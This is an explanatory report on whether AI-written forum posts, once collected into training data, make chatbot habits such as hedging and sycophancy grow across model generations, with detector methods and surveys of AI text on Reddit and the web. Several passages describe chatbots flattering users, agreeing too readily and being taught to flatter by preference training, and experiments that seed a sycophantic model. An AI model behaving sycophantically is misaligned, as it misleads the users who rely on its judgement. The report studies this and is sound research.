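# AI-written forum posts in training data: do chatbot habits grow from one model generation to the next?

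## What the feedback loop is and what it would take

A language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large number of examples. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used chatbots to write everything from emails to poetry and have put much of the result online. Developers keep collecting text from the web to train newer models, so some of that text comes from earlier models, as an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, pointed out.

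People often complain that chatbots qualify every claim and agree too readily with whoever is asking. A new model trained on forum threads that contain many such replies may pick up the same habits. People may then post its replies to the same forums, and the next model may learn from them. It isn't obvious whether the habits would get stronger with each generation, stay the same or die out.

In this report, a *conversational training corpus* is text that a developer uses to train a model and in which people or chatbots address one another, such as forum threads, answers, comments and chat logs. A *trait* is a measurable habit of a model's writing or behaviour. *Hedging* is wording that weakens a claim or marks it as uncertain, such as "may" or "it depends". It is not a fault when the writer is unsure, and researchers can measure it fairly well by counting phrases. *Sycophancy* is telling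 users what they want to hear. It is harder to measure because the same praise may be sycophantic about a bad business plan but not about a good one, so a test has to consider what the user said and whether the user was right.

A *generation* is one turn of the loop, in which a developer trains a model, people publish its output, and a developer trains the next model on text that includes it. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this loop in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They trained a model on 8,000 posts by people, had it write new posts, and put those into a pool with fresh human posts. Then they trained a new model on 4,000 posts drawn from the pool, and continued this way for 20 generations. Real generations are less distinct, because several companies train models at overlapping times and a busy forum holds text from many of them.

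### From a forum post to a training set

Suppose someone asks on a home-repair forum whether to fix or replace a leaking twelve-year-old water heater. Another member pastes the question into a chatbot and posts the answer unchanged. The answer is four tidy paragraphs that open by praising the question and close by recommending a plumber. That reply is AI-written. If the member had typed a rough answer and asked the chatbot to polish it, the reply would be AI-assisted. Readers may not be able to tell either kind from the other replies in the thread.

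People choose which chatbot replies to post. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that they leave out what is false or makes no sense. The replies that reach a forum may therefore be more or less hedged or agreeable than the chatbot's average reply.

The reply can then reach a training set through a web crawl, in which a program visits page after page and saves a copy of each. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public collection of such copies. A developer strips menus and adverts from the saved pages, removes duplicates and apparent junk, and keeps the rest. If the water-heater thread passes these filters, the chatbot's four paragraphs enter the training set with it.

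The other route is a licensed data feed, in which a forum's owner sells direct access to its posts. Reddit has made the best-known deals. Columbia Journalism Review (2025) reports that Google agreed in February 2024 to pay $60 million a year, and cites an estimate of around $70 million a year for a similar deal with OpenAI a few months later. Google wrote in its announcement, *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, that it would receive posts in real time and in structured form, to "display, train on, and otherwise use" them. It added that the deal did not change its use of publicly crawlable pages for training. OpenAI (2024) described access to the same feed as a way to bring Reddit posts into ChatGPT and did not mention training, but according to Quartz (2026), the deal does let OpenAI train its models on them.

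Reddit has been restricting crawlers. In about late June 2024, it changed its robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers should leave alone, to exclude all of them (Willison, 2024). 404 Media reported that Reddit wanted to stop companies from scraping the site for training data, and that Google was exempt because of its deal with Reddit. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, however. At the end of October 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, outlined a firmer barrier that would require visitors to sign in to see most content, according to *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (Reuters, 2026). In *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, Vargas (2026) described this as a test beginning in the fourth quarter, so it is too early to know how much crawling it will prevent.

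An AI-written answer posted to Reddit today therefore seems more likely to reach a new model through a paid feed than through an open crawl. Posts on a small home-repair forum, which nobody is paying for, can probably reach a model only through a crawl. Older crawls still contain whatever they copied before sites restricted crawling.

Paying for a feed doesn't by itself keep chatbot text out. Google praised Reddit's "authentic, human conversations", and Huffman used similar words in the announcement with OpenAI. But neither company described any check that a person had written a given post.

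### The training stages, and where forum text goes in

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage. The model works through an enormous quantity of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result, a *base model*, can continue almost any kind of text. Given the first half of a forum thread, it will produce a plausible second half, with the tone and manners of the threads it learned from.

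In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. This trains the model to reply to prompts rather than just continue documents. People write some of the examples, but developers increasingly use other models to write them.

*Preference training* comes after that. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, people or a scoring model pick the better one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a separate scoring model on people's choices and then train the chatbot to score well. In the other, direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a scoring model. If the people choosing tend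 to prefer flattering answers, either method can teach the chatbot to flatter.

Forum text enters training mainly during pretraining, which uses web text in bulk. Smaller amounts can enter later, when a developer turns a question and its best answer into an SFT example or treats the votes on rival answers as preferences. But the water-heater reply most likely enters during pretraining, as one document among billions. A habit that a base model picks up from forums then has to survive two more training stages before it shows in the chatbot that people use and copy from.

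Model output also reaches later models without passing through forums. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) note that earlier models often write or rank the candidate answers used in preference training. Developers choose to use that output and know where it came from, whereas they collect AI-written forum posts by accident and without labels.

### Why developers want forum text

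A forum thread is close in form to a chatbot conversation, with a question in ordinary words followed by attempts to answer it. Threads also contain disagreement. In a thread about water heaters, one person might give an answer, another might call it wrong and dangerous, and a third might explain which of them is right and for which model. People also write in threads as they talk, with slang, jokes and half-finished sentences that encyclopaedias and newspapers mostly leave out.

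Pitching Reddit to investors in 2026, Huffman said it offers "deep discussions, passionate debates, and lived experiences", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. The size of the licensing deals suggests that the buyers at least partly agree, but they are also paying to show fresh posts in search results and chatbot answers, so the price doesn't show what the text is worth for training alone. Kovač and colleagues, however, cite Reddit as an example of a lower-quality data source. They still chose it, along with Twitter, for their experiments, partly because developers often scrape both sites and partly because both are likely to fill up with AI-written posts.

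A feedback loop would probably first damage the record of disagreement in forum threads. A base model learns what an objection looks like from threads in which people object. If chatbots object less often than people do, replacing human replies with chatbot replies leaves fewer examples to learn from, even if the total amount of forum text stays the same or grows.

### What an amplifying loop needs

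For a habit to grow from one generation to the next by way of forums, four things have to be true together.

1. **People and bots post AI text in quantity.** The evidence comes from surveys with detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text. Such surveys give an AI share, *m*, the fraction of a body of text that is AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and when the true share is small, human posts wrongly flagged can make up a large part of the count.

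2. **The text survives into training data.** A forum can be full of chatbot replies that no model ever learns from, because crawlers can't reach them or a filter throws them out. Audits of web crawls and of open training sets test this. Outsiders can't audit a private feed in the same way, which leaves a gap exactly where the largest forum is concerned.

3. **The next model picks up the trait.** There has to be something to pick up, so comparisons of chatbot posts with human posts come first. After that, the useful evidence comes from testing a model after pretraining, after SFT and after preference training, to see at which stage the habit appears.

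4. **The trait comes out stronger than it went in.** Mathematics can show under what assumptions this would happen. Retraining experiments, in which researchers train a chain of models on one another's output, can show whether it does. The experiments are far smaller than the real thing: Roe and colleagues describe theirs as many orders of magnitude below full pretraining.

The first two conditions together determine how much of the training set is AI-written forum text. As an invented example, if 10% of forum text is AI-written, forum text makes up 5% of the training set, and filters remove half of the AI-written part, then AI-written forum text is about 0.25% of the training set. That may or may not be enough to matter, but it is much less than the 10% that surveying the forum would show.

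The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, and it is easily confused with the third. Suppose people hedge in 10 sentences out of 100, a chatbot hedges in 20, and a new model trained partly on the chatbot's posts hedges in 13. The new model has picked up the trait, since it hedges more than people do, but it hedges less than the chatbot. For the loop to amplify the trait, the new model would have to hedge in more than 20. There is no obvious reason why imitating a mixture of human and chatbot text would produce more hedging than either contains. Selection might amplify a trait such as agreeableness if people preferentially post or upvote the most agreeable replies. Preference training might also do so if it adds more agreeableness to a base model that already has some.

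### A one-time shift, a loss of variety, and growth

Reports of chatbot-like writing on the web often treat three different outcomes as one. The table uses invented numbers to show how they differ. Each figure is the number of hedged sentences per hundred, and each model learns partly from the previous model's output.

| Outcome | Human text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
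| One-time shift | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Loss of variety: average | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss of variety: bluntest to most cautious answer | 0–40 | 2–30 | 4–22 | 6–16 | 8–12 |
| Growth over generations | 10 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 29 |

In a *one-time shift*, models write differently from people, but the difference stays the same size from one model to the next. It may be large, and people may dislike it.

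A *loss of variety* is the disappearance of unusual content, and its severe form is called model collapse. Any finite sample of a model's output will miss some rare things, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn them. "Once you don't sample, then they disappear," Gal told Communications of the ACM. In the same article, Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, added that new model text on the web joins the existing human text rather than replacing it, which slows the loss. Kovač and colleagues measure variety by how much a model's texts differ in meaning, which can fall while the average amount of hedging stays the same.

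*Growth over generations* is the only one of the three that deserves the name amplification. Roe and colleagues define it strictly. They first train a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and call the result the seed model. Another model then scores each later model's answers for the strength of the trait, from 1 to 100. If *s* is that score, the change at cycle *j* is

Δ*ⱼ* = *s*(model *j*) − *s*(seed model),

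and a run counts as amplification if Δ*ⱼ* reaches at least 15 points at the fourth cycle or later. They speak of *maintenance* when the trait stays roughly level and *decay* when it weakens. Because the comparison starts from a model that already has the trait, the initial jump doesn't count. Kovač and colleagues take the same precaution when they divide their final scores by the scores after a single round of training. The 15-point threshold keeps out random noise in the scoring, but it has a cost: a trait that crept up by one point per cycle for ten cycles would not register.

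Different outcomes can also look alike. If blunt answers are rare and disappear over a few generations, the average rate of hedging rises until none are left, which looks like growth. A forum can sound more like a chatbot every year because more of its members use one, even if the models haven't changed. Two successive chatbots may flatter users equally because their developer gave both the same preference training, rather than because of forum text. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to take the same measurement on at least three successive models, each trained on text from the one before, and preferably also on a parallel chain of models trained only on human text.

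## How much forum text is AI-written: surveys with detectors

Surveys with detectors suggest that AI text is less common on Reddit, the largest forum, than people often say. In the spring of 2026, about 2% of the replies that readers saw looked AI-written, as did about 12% of the posts that start threads. Shares on Quora and LinkedIn have been higher, ranging from about a fifth to two fifths. These figures are estimates, because forums don't record whether a person or an AI wrote a post, and many posts are too short or too informal for detectors to work well.

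### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is, because chatbots choose probable words more consistently than people do. Fast-DetectGPT, which two of the Reddit surveys below use, runs the text through a small language model and checks how probable that model rated each token, given the text before it. The scoring model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text.

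Some passages are predictable whoever writes them, so the detector also works out how probable the scoring model's own choices would have been at the same points. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give a formula that amounts to

score = (*L* − *E*) / √*V*

Here *L* is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actual tokens. *E* and *V* are the mean and variance that sum would have if the scoring model had drawn each token from its own probabilities. A higher score means more machine-like text.

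Suppose the scoring model allows only three next words, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected log-probability is about −0.8. The most likely word has a log-probability of about −0.4, which adds 0.4 to the top of the fraction. The least likely word has a log-probability of about −2.3, which subtracts 1.5. A single unlikely word can't show who wrote the text, but the differences add up over a few hundred tokens. Binoculars, another detector of this kind, uses two language models instead of one and does better on short text.

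The other kind of detector is a classifier, a model trained on human and AI-written texts to tell them apart. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one from about 14 million samples written by people and 29 million written by 12 models. It correctly labelled about 98% of a separate test set. Pangram, a company that sells a classifier, has released a free version, Open Pangram, which gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Classifiers can pick up patterns that nobody has thought to look for, but they may do worse on text unlike their training examples. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) avoided them for Reddit in *Machines in the Crowd?*, partly because most classifiers had been trained on news articles and essays.

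Most detectors are unreliable on short text. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the detector Binoculars on texts of different lengths. For texts of up to ten words, it flagged 62% of the AI-written ones and 35% of the human ones. For texts of 11 to 50 words, it flagged 97% of the AI-written ones and 18% of the human ones. Surveys therefore leave out short posts, which make up a large share of forum posts. La Cava and colleagues collected 38 million Reddit comments and kept the 9 million with at least 250 tokens.

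Newer chatbots are harder to detect, at least for Fast-DetectGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki took 300 real Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and had four chatbots write matching posts and replies. They measured how often the detector would score a random AI text above a random human one, where 50% is chance. For posts, the figure ranged from 97% with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 88% with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model. For replies, it was 79% with GPT-4o and between 55% and 66% with the other three. A survey using Fast-DetectGPT on ordinary-length comments could miss most of what a recent chatbot wrote.

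Errors also depend on who is writing. Ibrahim and Zaki cite earlier evidence that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a test of an old OpenAI detector, built for GPT-2 output, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. That difference is small, some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written, and Sun and colleagues found an OpenAI detector of the same type nearly useless on text from newer models. Still, a false positive rate measured on one forum may not hold on another with different members.

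### From flagged posts to AI-written posts

The share of posts that a detector flags is not the AI share. Let *q* be the flagged share, *m* the true AI share, *d* the detection rate (the share of AI-written posts that the detector catches) and *f* the false positive rate. The flagged posts are the AI-written ones it catches plus the human ones it gets wrong:

*q* = *m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*

Solving for the true share gives

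*m* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Sun and colleagues' Reddit survey shows how much this can matter. Their detector flagged about 2.5% of comments at the end of the period, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% of Reddit comments that they took to be human because they dated from before 2022. If it catches 98% of AI-written comments, which is an assumption based on its accuracy in testing, the true share is

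(2.5 − 1.7) / (98 − 1.7) ≈ 0.8%

Out of 100,000 comments, about 830 would then be AI-written, and the detector would catch about 814 of them. It would also flag about 1,686 comments written by people, so about two out of three flagged comments would be false alarms.

When the true share is this small, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. From January to November 2022, before almost anyone was using a chatbot on Reddit, the same detector flagged only about 1.3% of comments. If that is the better estimate of its false positive rate, the AI share is 1.2% instead of 0.8%. If the detector caught only half of AI-written comments, the share would be about 1.7%, roughly twice the lowest estimate.

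False positives hardly matter when the flagged share is high. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 37% of articles on Medium, a blogging site, and the same correction for false positives still leaves almost 37%. AI text that the detector misses is the bigger concern at that level.

### Medium, Quora and Reddit up to 2024

Sun and colleagues' survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it covers three sites month by month, before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 1.17 million Medium articles and 245,000 Quora answers from January 2022 to October 2024, and 982,000 Reddit comments from January 2022 to July 2024. They report the raw share of texts flagged as AI-written, and measured false positives separately without subtracting them.

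On Medium, the flagged share was below 2% until November 2022, about 10% in December and 30% by the following July, and then grew slowly to 37%. On Quora, it jumped to 15% in December 2022 and reached 39% in August 2023. Sun and colleagues' summary presents 39% as Quora's final level, but their monthly figures show that the share later fell to between 22% and 31% for most of 2024 and to about 20% that autumn. They suggest that Quora's own chatbot service, Poe, first encouraged people to post AI answers and then disappointed them.

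The share of Reddit text flagged as AI-written rose slightly in early 2023 and then stayed between 1.9% and 3.0%, or about 0.2% to 1.3% after the correction.

A site-wide average can hide communities with much more. La Cava and colleagues looked for these in 51 popular subreddits (Reddit's topic-based communities) from 2022 to 2024. They applied Fast-DetectGPT to long comments only, and flagged a comment only when the estimated probability that a machine wrote it was at least 99%. Most subreddits stayed low, but a few had striking months:

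| Type of community | Highest monthly share | Subreddit | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.5% | r/teenagers | February 2023 |
| Social support | 7.7% | r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.3% | r/askscience | July 2023 |
| Casual chat | 3.1% | r/funny | May 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.3% | r/politics | September 2023 |

The figure for r/teenagers is doubtful because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues read some of these comments and found missing punctuation and repeated patterns, which they attribute to earlier text generators. The comments could just as well be false alarms, since a teenager who pastes the same line repeatedly also produces very predictable text. The r/askscience figure is easier to believe, because people go there with questions that a chatbot can answer in full. Subreddits for people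 in distress, such as r/SuicideWatch, had hardly any flagged comments.

La Cava and colleagues chose a strict cut-off of 99% to avoid false alarms, so they probably miss many AI comments. They report that lowering it to 95% doubles the estimate. A 99% cut-off doesn't mean a 1% false positive rate, and they don't correct for false positives or missed AI comments. The peaks are therefore evidence of where AI comments cluster, not of how many there are. The flagged comments also cluster by person, with about 2% of active users posting all of them.

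### What readers saw in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Pangram. In April 2026, the company released a Chrome extension that checks posts for AI text as the user scrolls, and it asked users to share the results for research. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* gives the fullest account of the report that followed in July. The report covers 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from five platforms, counting each post once.

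Reddit had the lowest AI share of the five, at 4.4%, but replies and top-level posts (the ones that start threads) differed sharply. Pangram classed 98.1% of the replies as human. Among top-level posts, 11.6% were AI-written. Longer text was also more likely to be AI-written on every platform except Substack, a newsletter site. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the percentage of posts that Pangram classed as fully AI-written:

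| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

PPC Land reports that top-level posts on Reddit were about five times as likely as replies of similar length to be AI-written, so the greater length of top-level posts doesn't explain the difference. People may have more reason to use a chatbot when they want an audience than when they want to answer someone. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, companies also promote their products on Reddit because AI search tools draw on it. Some of that promotion probably appears as new threads.

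For training, the share of words matters more than the share of posts. A 600-word AI-written story gives a model as much text to learn from as ten 60-word human replies. Since long Reddit posts are AI-written more often than short ones, the AI share by words in Pangram's sample must be higher than 4.4%, though probably below the 13% for long posts. Including the many replies under 50 words, which Pangram did not check, would lower this share a little if people wrote most of them.

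Pangram sells AI-text detectors, so it benefits commercially from findings that AI text is widespread and from a reputation for accuracy. It claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. If that rate holds for Reddit replies, false positives make up very little of the 1.9% that it did not class as human. But if the real rate for such casual writing were 1%, they would make up about half.

Tests by Dolezal and colleagues give the claim some outside support. They found that Pangram's commercial detector made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words. (Pangram later gave them a research grant, which they say they applied for only after choosing the detector.) But the AI text in their tests came straight from a chatbot. AI text is harder to detect when a forum member swaps a few words or asks the chatbot for typos and no capital letters, so AI text that Pangram missed may be a bigger problem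 than false alarms.

The sample is also unusual because it includes only what people who installed an AI detector read. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that this makes the figures a "lower bound", because such people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but feeds and votes also affect what people see, and a developer that buys all of Reddit's posts also gets the ones nobody read. It isn't clear whether the unread posts contain more AI text or less.

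Ibrahim and Zaki provide a check that does not depend on Pangram or its users. They tested whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human posting on Reddit. They compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. (A few lacked enough data for the detector tests.) They averaged the Fast-DetectGPT scores in each group for 2021–22 and 2024–25, rather than labelling individual posts, and checked whether the average had risen more in one group than in the other. This comparison cancels out any detector bias that stayed the same over time.

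The share of AI-written posts rose about 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones. Replies showed no extra increase. This comparison can't measure the total increase, because it would show nothing if both groups had gained ten points. The results do count against the idea that chatbots have taken over question-and-answer threads in particular. The result for replies would matter most, but it is also the weakest, because Fast-DetectGPT recognises AI-written replies poorly. Binoculars also found no extra increase in replies. It recognised replies by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 fairly well but did badly on those by the other two chatbots.

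The share of Reddit replies flagged as AI-written in Pangram's 2026 data is close to what Sun and colleagues flagged in 2024, at about 2% before any correction. The two figures don't show whether AI replies have stopped spreading on Reddit, because they come from different detectors and samples, and chatbot writing gets harder to recognise each year.

None of these platform surveys covers Stack Overflow, Hacker News or small independent forums. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, bans AI-written answers, but *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) reports a significant increase in them. The paper introduces a classifier built for the site, which moderators used to find and remove suspected cases. We can't tell from those removals what share of all answers a chatbot wrote.

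### Why moderators' estimates are higher

Some Reddit moderators have estimated that up to half of submissions are AI-written or AI-assisted. That is about four times Pangram's estimate for top-level posts and about 25 times its estimate for replies. The moderators and Pangram could both be roughly right, because their estimates cover different sets of posts.

Moderators see submissions before any have been removed, while surveys mostly cover what is left. Ibrahim and Zaki, for instance, dropped deleted and removed posts from their sample. Suppose a subreddit receives 1,000 submissions, 500 of them AI-written, and moderators and spam filters remove 430 of the AI-written ones and nothing else. Then 70 of the remaining 570 posts, or about 12%, are AI-written, which is almost exactly Pangram's figure for top-level posts. But the moderators and filters would have to catch 86% of the AI-written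 posts without removing any human ones, which seems unrealistic, so removal probably explains only part of the gap.

Differing definitions explain some more of the gap. Moderators may well count AI-assisted posts as "AI", while detectors can put them in a separate category. Pangram classed 24% of long articles on X as fully AI-written and another 23% as AI-assisted or mixed, so the broader definition nearly doubles the share. If the same were true of top-level posts on Reddit, the share there would rise from 12% to over 20%.

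Estimates also depend on which community is sampled. Complaints about AI-written posts come up most readily in subreddits built around personal stories, which are easy to invent with a chatbot and can attract a lot of attention. Datomancer's *How much of Reddit is just AI slop* (2025), a blog post, puts the share in r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, at 23%. It describes those posts only as "potentially" AI-written, so the figure deserves less weight than the larger surveys, but such a subreddit could plausibly be well above the Reddit average.

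Moderators can also be wrong. They judge by signs such as em dashes, which plenty of people use, and they rarely find out who wrote a post. They also spend their time on posts that other members have reported, which may make AI text look more common than it is. But they know their regulars and can see an account's history, while a detector has only the text. An estimate of half is hard to accept for Reddit as a whole, though it may be close for the queue of new submissions in a popular story subreddit.

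The feedback loop depends mainly on the posts that moderators leave up, because crawlers usually collect posts after moderation. A live feed like the one Google pays for could also contain AI posts that moderators remove an hour later, unless the buyer deletes its copies.

### The web as a whole

Much higher figures, such as a third of the web, come from surveys of web pages in general. These differ in what they count.

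Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram and counted pages that scored at least 0.2, a cut-off low enough to include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot heavily edited. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the methodology Pew Research Center published with the survey. The researchers used those pages to make a separate estimate for pages published since ChatGPT's release.

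Dolezal and colleagues looked at new websites instead. They drew monthly samples, covering August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Their sampling limits the weight of heavily archived sites and corrects for the Archive saving more pages in later years. They took the longest paragraph from the oldest copy of each address, dropped paragraphs that had fewer than 100 words or weren't in English, and checked the rest with Pangram's commercial detector.

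*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages. The study combined Open Pangram with Binoculars for pages containing English and used Open Pangram alone for the rest. Its statistical model works roughly like the correction formula, but it uses separate error rates for different languages, kinds of site and lengths of text, and includes the uncertainty in those rates in the result.

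| Survey | What it counts | AI share, including AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages among these, published since ChatGPT | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |

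The 10% estimate is lower than the two 35% estimates mostly because it covers everything online, including pages written before ChatGPT existed, while they cover only newer pages. Old posts also lower the AI-written share of a forum's archive. If the home-repair forum has gained the same number of posts every year since 2010, and 10% of those since the start of 2023 are AI-written, its archive at the end of 2026 is only about 2.4% AI-written. The two 35% estimates agree less closely than they seem to, because one covers more than three years of publishing and the other only the newest sites. Pages that carry a date may also be unrepresentative, for instance if more of them are blog posts.

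The gap between Bestvater and colleagues' 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% is harder to explain, since both studies used Open Pangram on English pages from the same archive, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues object that an uncorrected share includes the detector's errors. But false positives can't explain the gap, because Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and correcting for that would make the 10% slightly smaller.

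Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of those in the archive. Applying the same limit to Bestvater and colleagues' data would raise their share to at most about 17%, even if every page they flagged were long enough. For missed pages alone to explain the remaining gap between 17% and 33%, Open Pangram would have to miss roughly half of all AI pages. It might miss that many, especially where a chatbot only edited the text, and differences in how the two teams extracted text and set cut-offs may explain some of the gap. Still, the higher estimate seems to depend a good deal on AI text that the detector did not flag.

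All three surveys and Pangram's own report rely on the company's technology, so a blind spot common to its detectors would affect them all. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, another detector. They chose not to use Pangram's newest commercial detector as a further source of evidence because its errors were too similar to those of the free version.

AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and WordPress.org, 12% of pages contained AI text, compared with 28% in the bottom group. A small home-repair forum would probably rank near the bottom, but it has little in common with the other sites there, such as those of a dog-walking service, a hair salon and a roofing contractor. These businesses' owners need some text for a website and may be glad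 not to write it. People who answer a stranger's question about a water heater usually do so because they want to, so they have less reason to use a chatbot.

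## How AI-written posts differ in style from human ones

A model can learn a chatbot habit from forum text only if AI-written posts show that habit more than human posts do. There is good evidence that chatbots are warmer than people, praise more, and criticise the person they are answering less. The evidence on hedging is weaker. Some studies find that chatbots hedge more than people and others find that they hedge less, apparently depending on the setting.

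### Warmth, praise and votes on Reddit

La Cava and colleagues compared the Reddit comments that their detector had flagged with the rest. They used six classifiers, trained on Reddit comments, that each estimate how likely a sentence is to carry one social signal: knowledge, status (praise, thanks or admiration), support (emotional or practical help), fun, conflict or similarity (shared interests or outlook). A comment's score depends on its strongest sentence, so a single compliment can give a long comment a high status score. Because longer comments have more chances to contain a strong sentence, the scoring method lowers their scores. This adjustment matters because flagged comments in information-seeking communities were longer, averaging 335 words compared with 264 for the others.

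Flagged comments scored higher on status in all five types of community, and higher on support in three of them (information seeking, social support and casual chat). Human comments scored higher on similarity in all five, presumably because a chatbot has no personal experience of the problems people post about. In discussion communities such as r/changemyview, human comments scored higher on both conflict and support. La Cava and colleagues attribute this to people in debates both confronting opponents and backing those who agree with them.

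Votes could strengthen these habits if developers favour highly rated comments when they choose training text. La Cava and colleagues compared scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in every subreddit and month with at least 50 flagged and 50 human comments. They found no consistent difference in 76 of the 102 comparisons, and the flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26.

Ten of those 25 came from r/relationship_advice, with an average effect size of 0.28. In a random pair of one flagged and one human comment, the flagged one would score higher 28 percentage points more often than it would score lower. But the average leaves out resamples of the data that showed no significant difference, which makes the effect look larger. Another seven came from r/teenagers, starting in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The comparison also doesn't account for topic or the author's popularity.

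Results were more evenly split among posts that start threads. AI text did worse in eight of the 14 subreddit-quarters with a clear difference, including four in r/CryptoCurrency, and better in six, all in r/AITAH and r/offmychest. Voters don't seem to filter out AI text reliably, and they may slightly prefer it where people ask for personal advice.

Because a detector chose these comments, some may be human. *I understand your perspective* (2026) avoids that problem by having three older models, including GPT-3.5, write replies to r/changemyview posts. The models' replies relied heavily on expressions of trust, which were the second rarest social signal in human comments that had changed the poster's mind. They also often combined several signals, while most human comments used one. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read simulated Reddit threads named politeness, positivity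 and excessive agreement among the signs that a model had written them.

### Mood, meaning and typical words on the web

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI text on their monthly samples of new websites. For each belief, they chose a measure and checked whether it rose and fell with the month's AI share. A correlation of 1 would mean the two moved in perfect step, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

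| What they measured | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 0.56 | Yes |
| Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | No |
| Repetitiveness | −0.02 | No |
| Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| False claims | −0.19 | No |

Any two things that both increased between 2022 and 2025 will correlate, so comparing pages directly is more informative. Pages with AI text had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the others. They were also a third more similar in meaning, but two random AI pages had very little in common: the average similarity was 0.070, against 0.053 for the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. Subject matter may explain part of both differences. Roofing contractors' sales pages, for example, are cheerful and similar to one another whoever writes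 them. If such businesses use chatbots more than other site owners do, that alone would make AI pages more cheerful and alike.

In a survey for the same paper, 83% of US adults agreed that distinct writing styles are disappearing. The web data neither confirm this nor rule it out. Dolezal and colleagues measured style by the three-character sequences that two pages share, which probably reflects vocabulary and spelling more than tone or rhythm. With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate loss of variety.

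Bestvater and colleagues counted specific habits instead, on English pages published since ChatGPT's release. These are their half-yearly averages per 10,000 words:

| Habit | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (before the last item in a list) | 34.0 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| 27 typical words and phrases, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
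| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The early 2023 figures probably rest on few pages, since the pages had to be only months old. Still, the timing suggests that successive models had different habits. Most of the rise in typical words came during 2023, while em dashes didn't become more common until 2025. The AI share of new pages grew throughout, so if every chatbot had the same habits, these counts should have risen together. A word that one model overuses can become less common again when the next model doesn't share the preference, even as AI text on the web increases.

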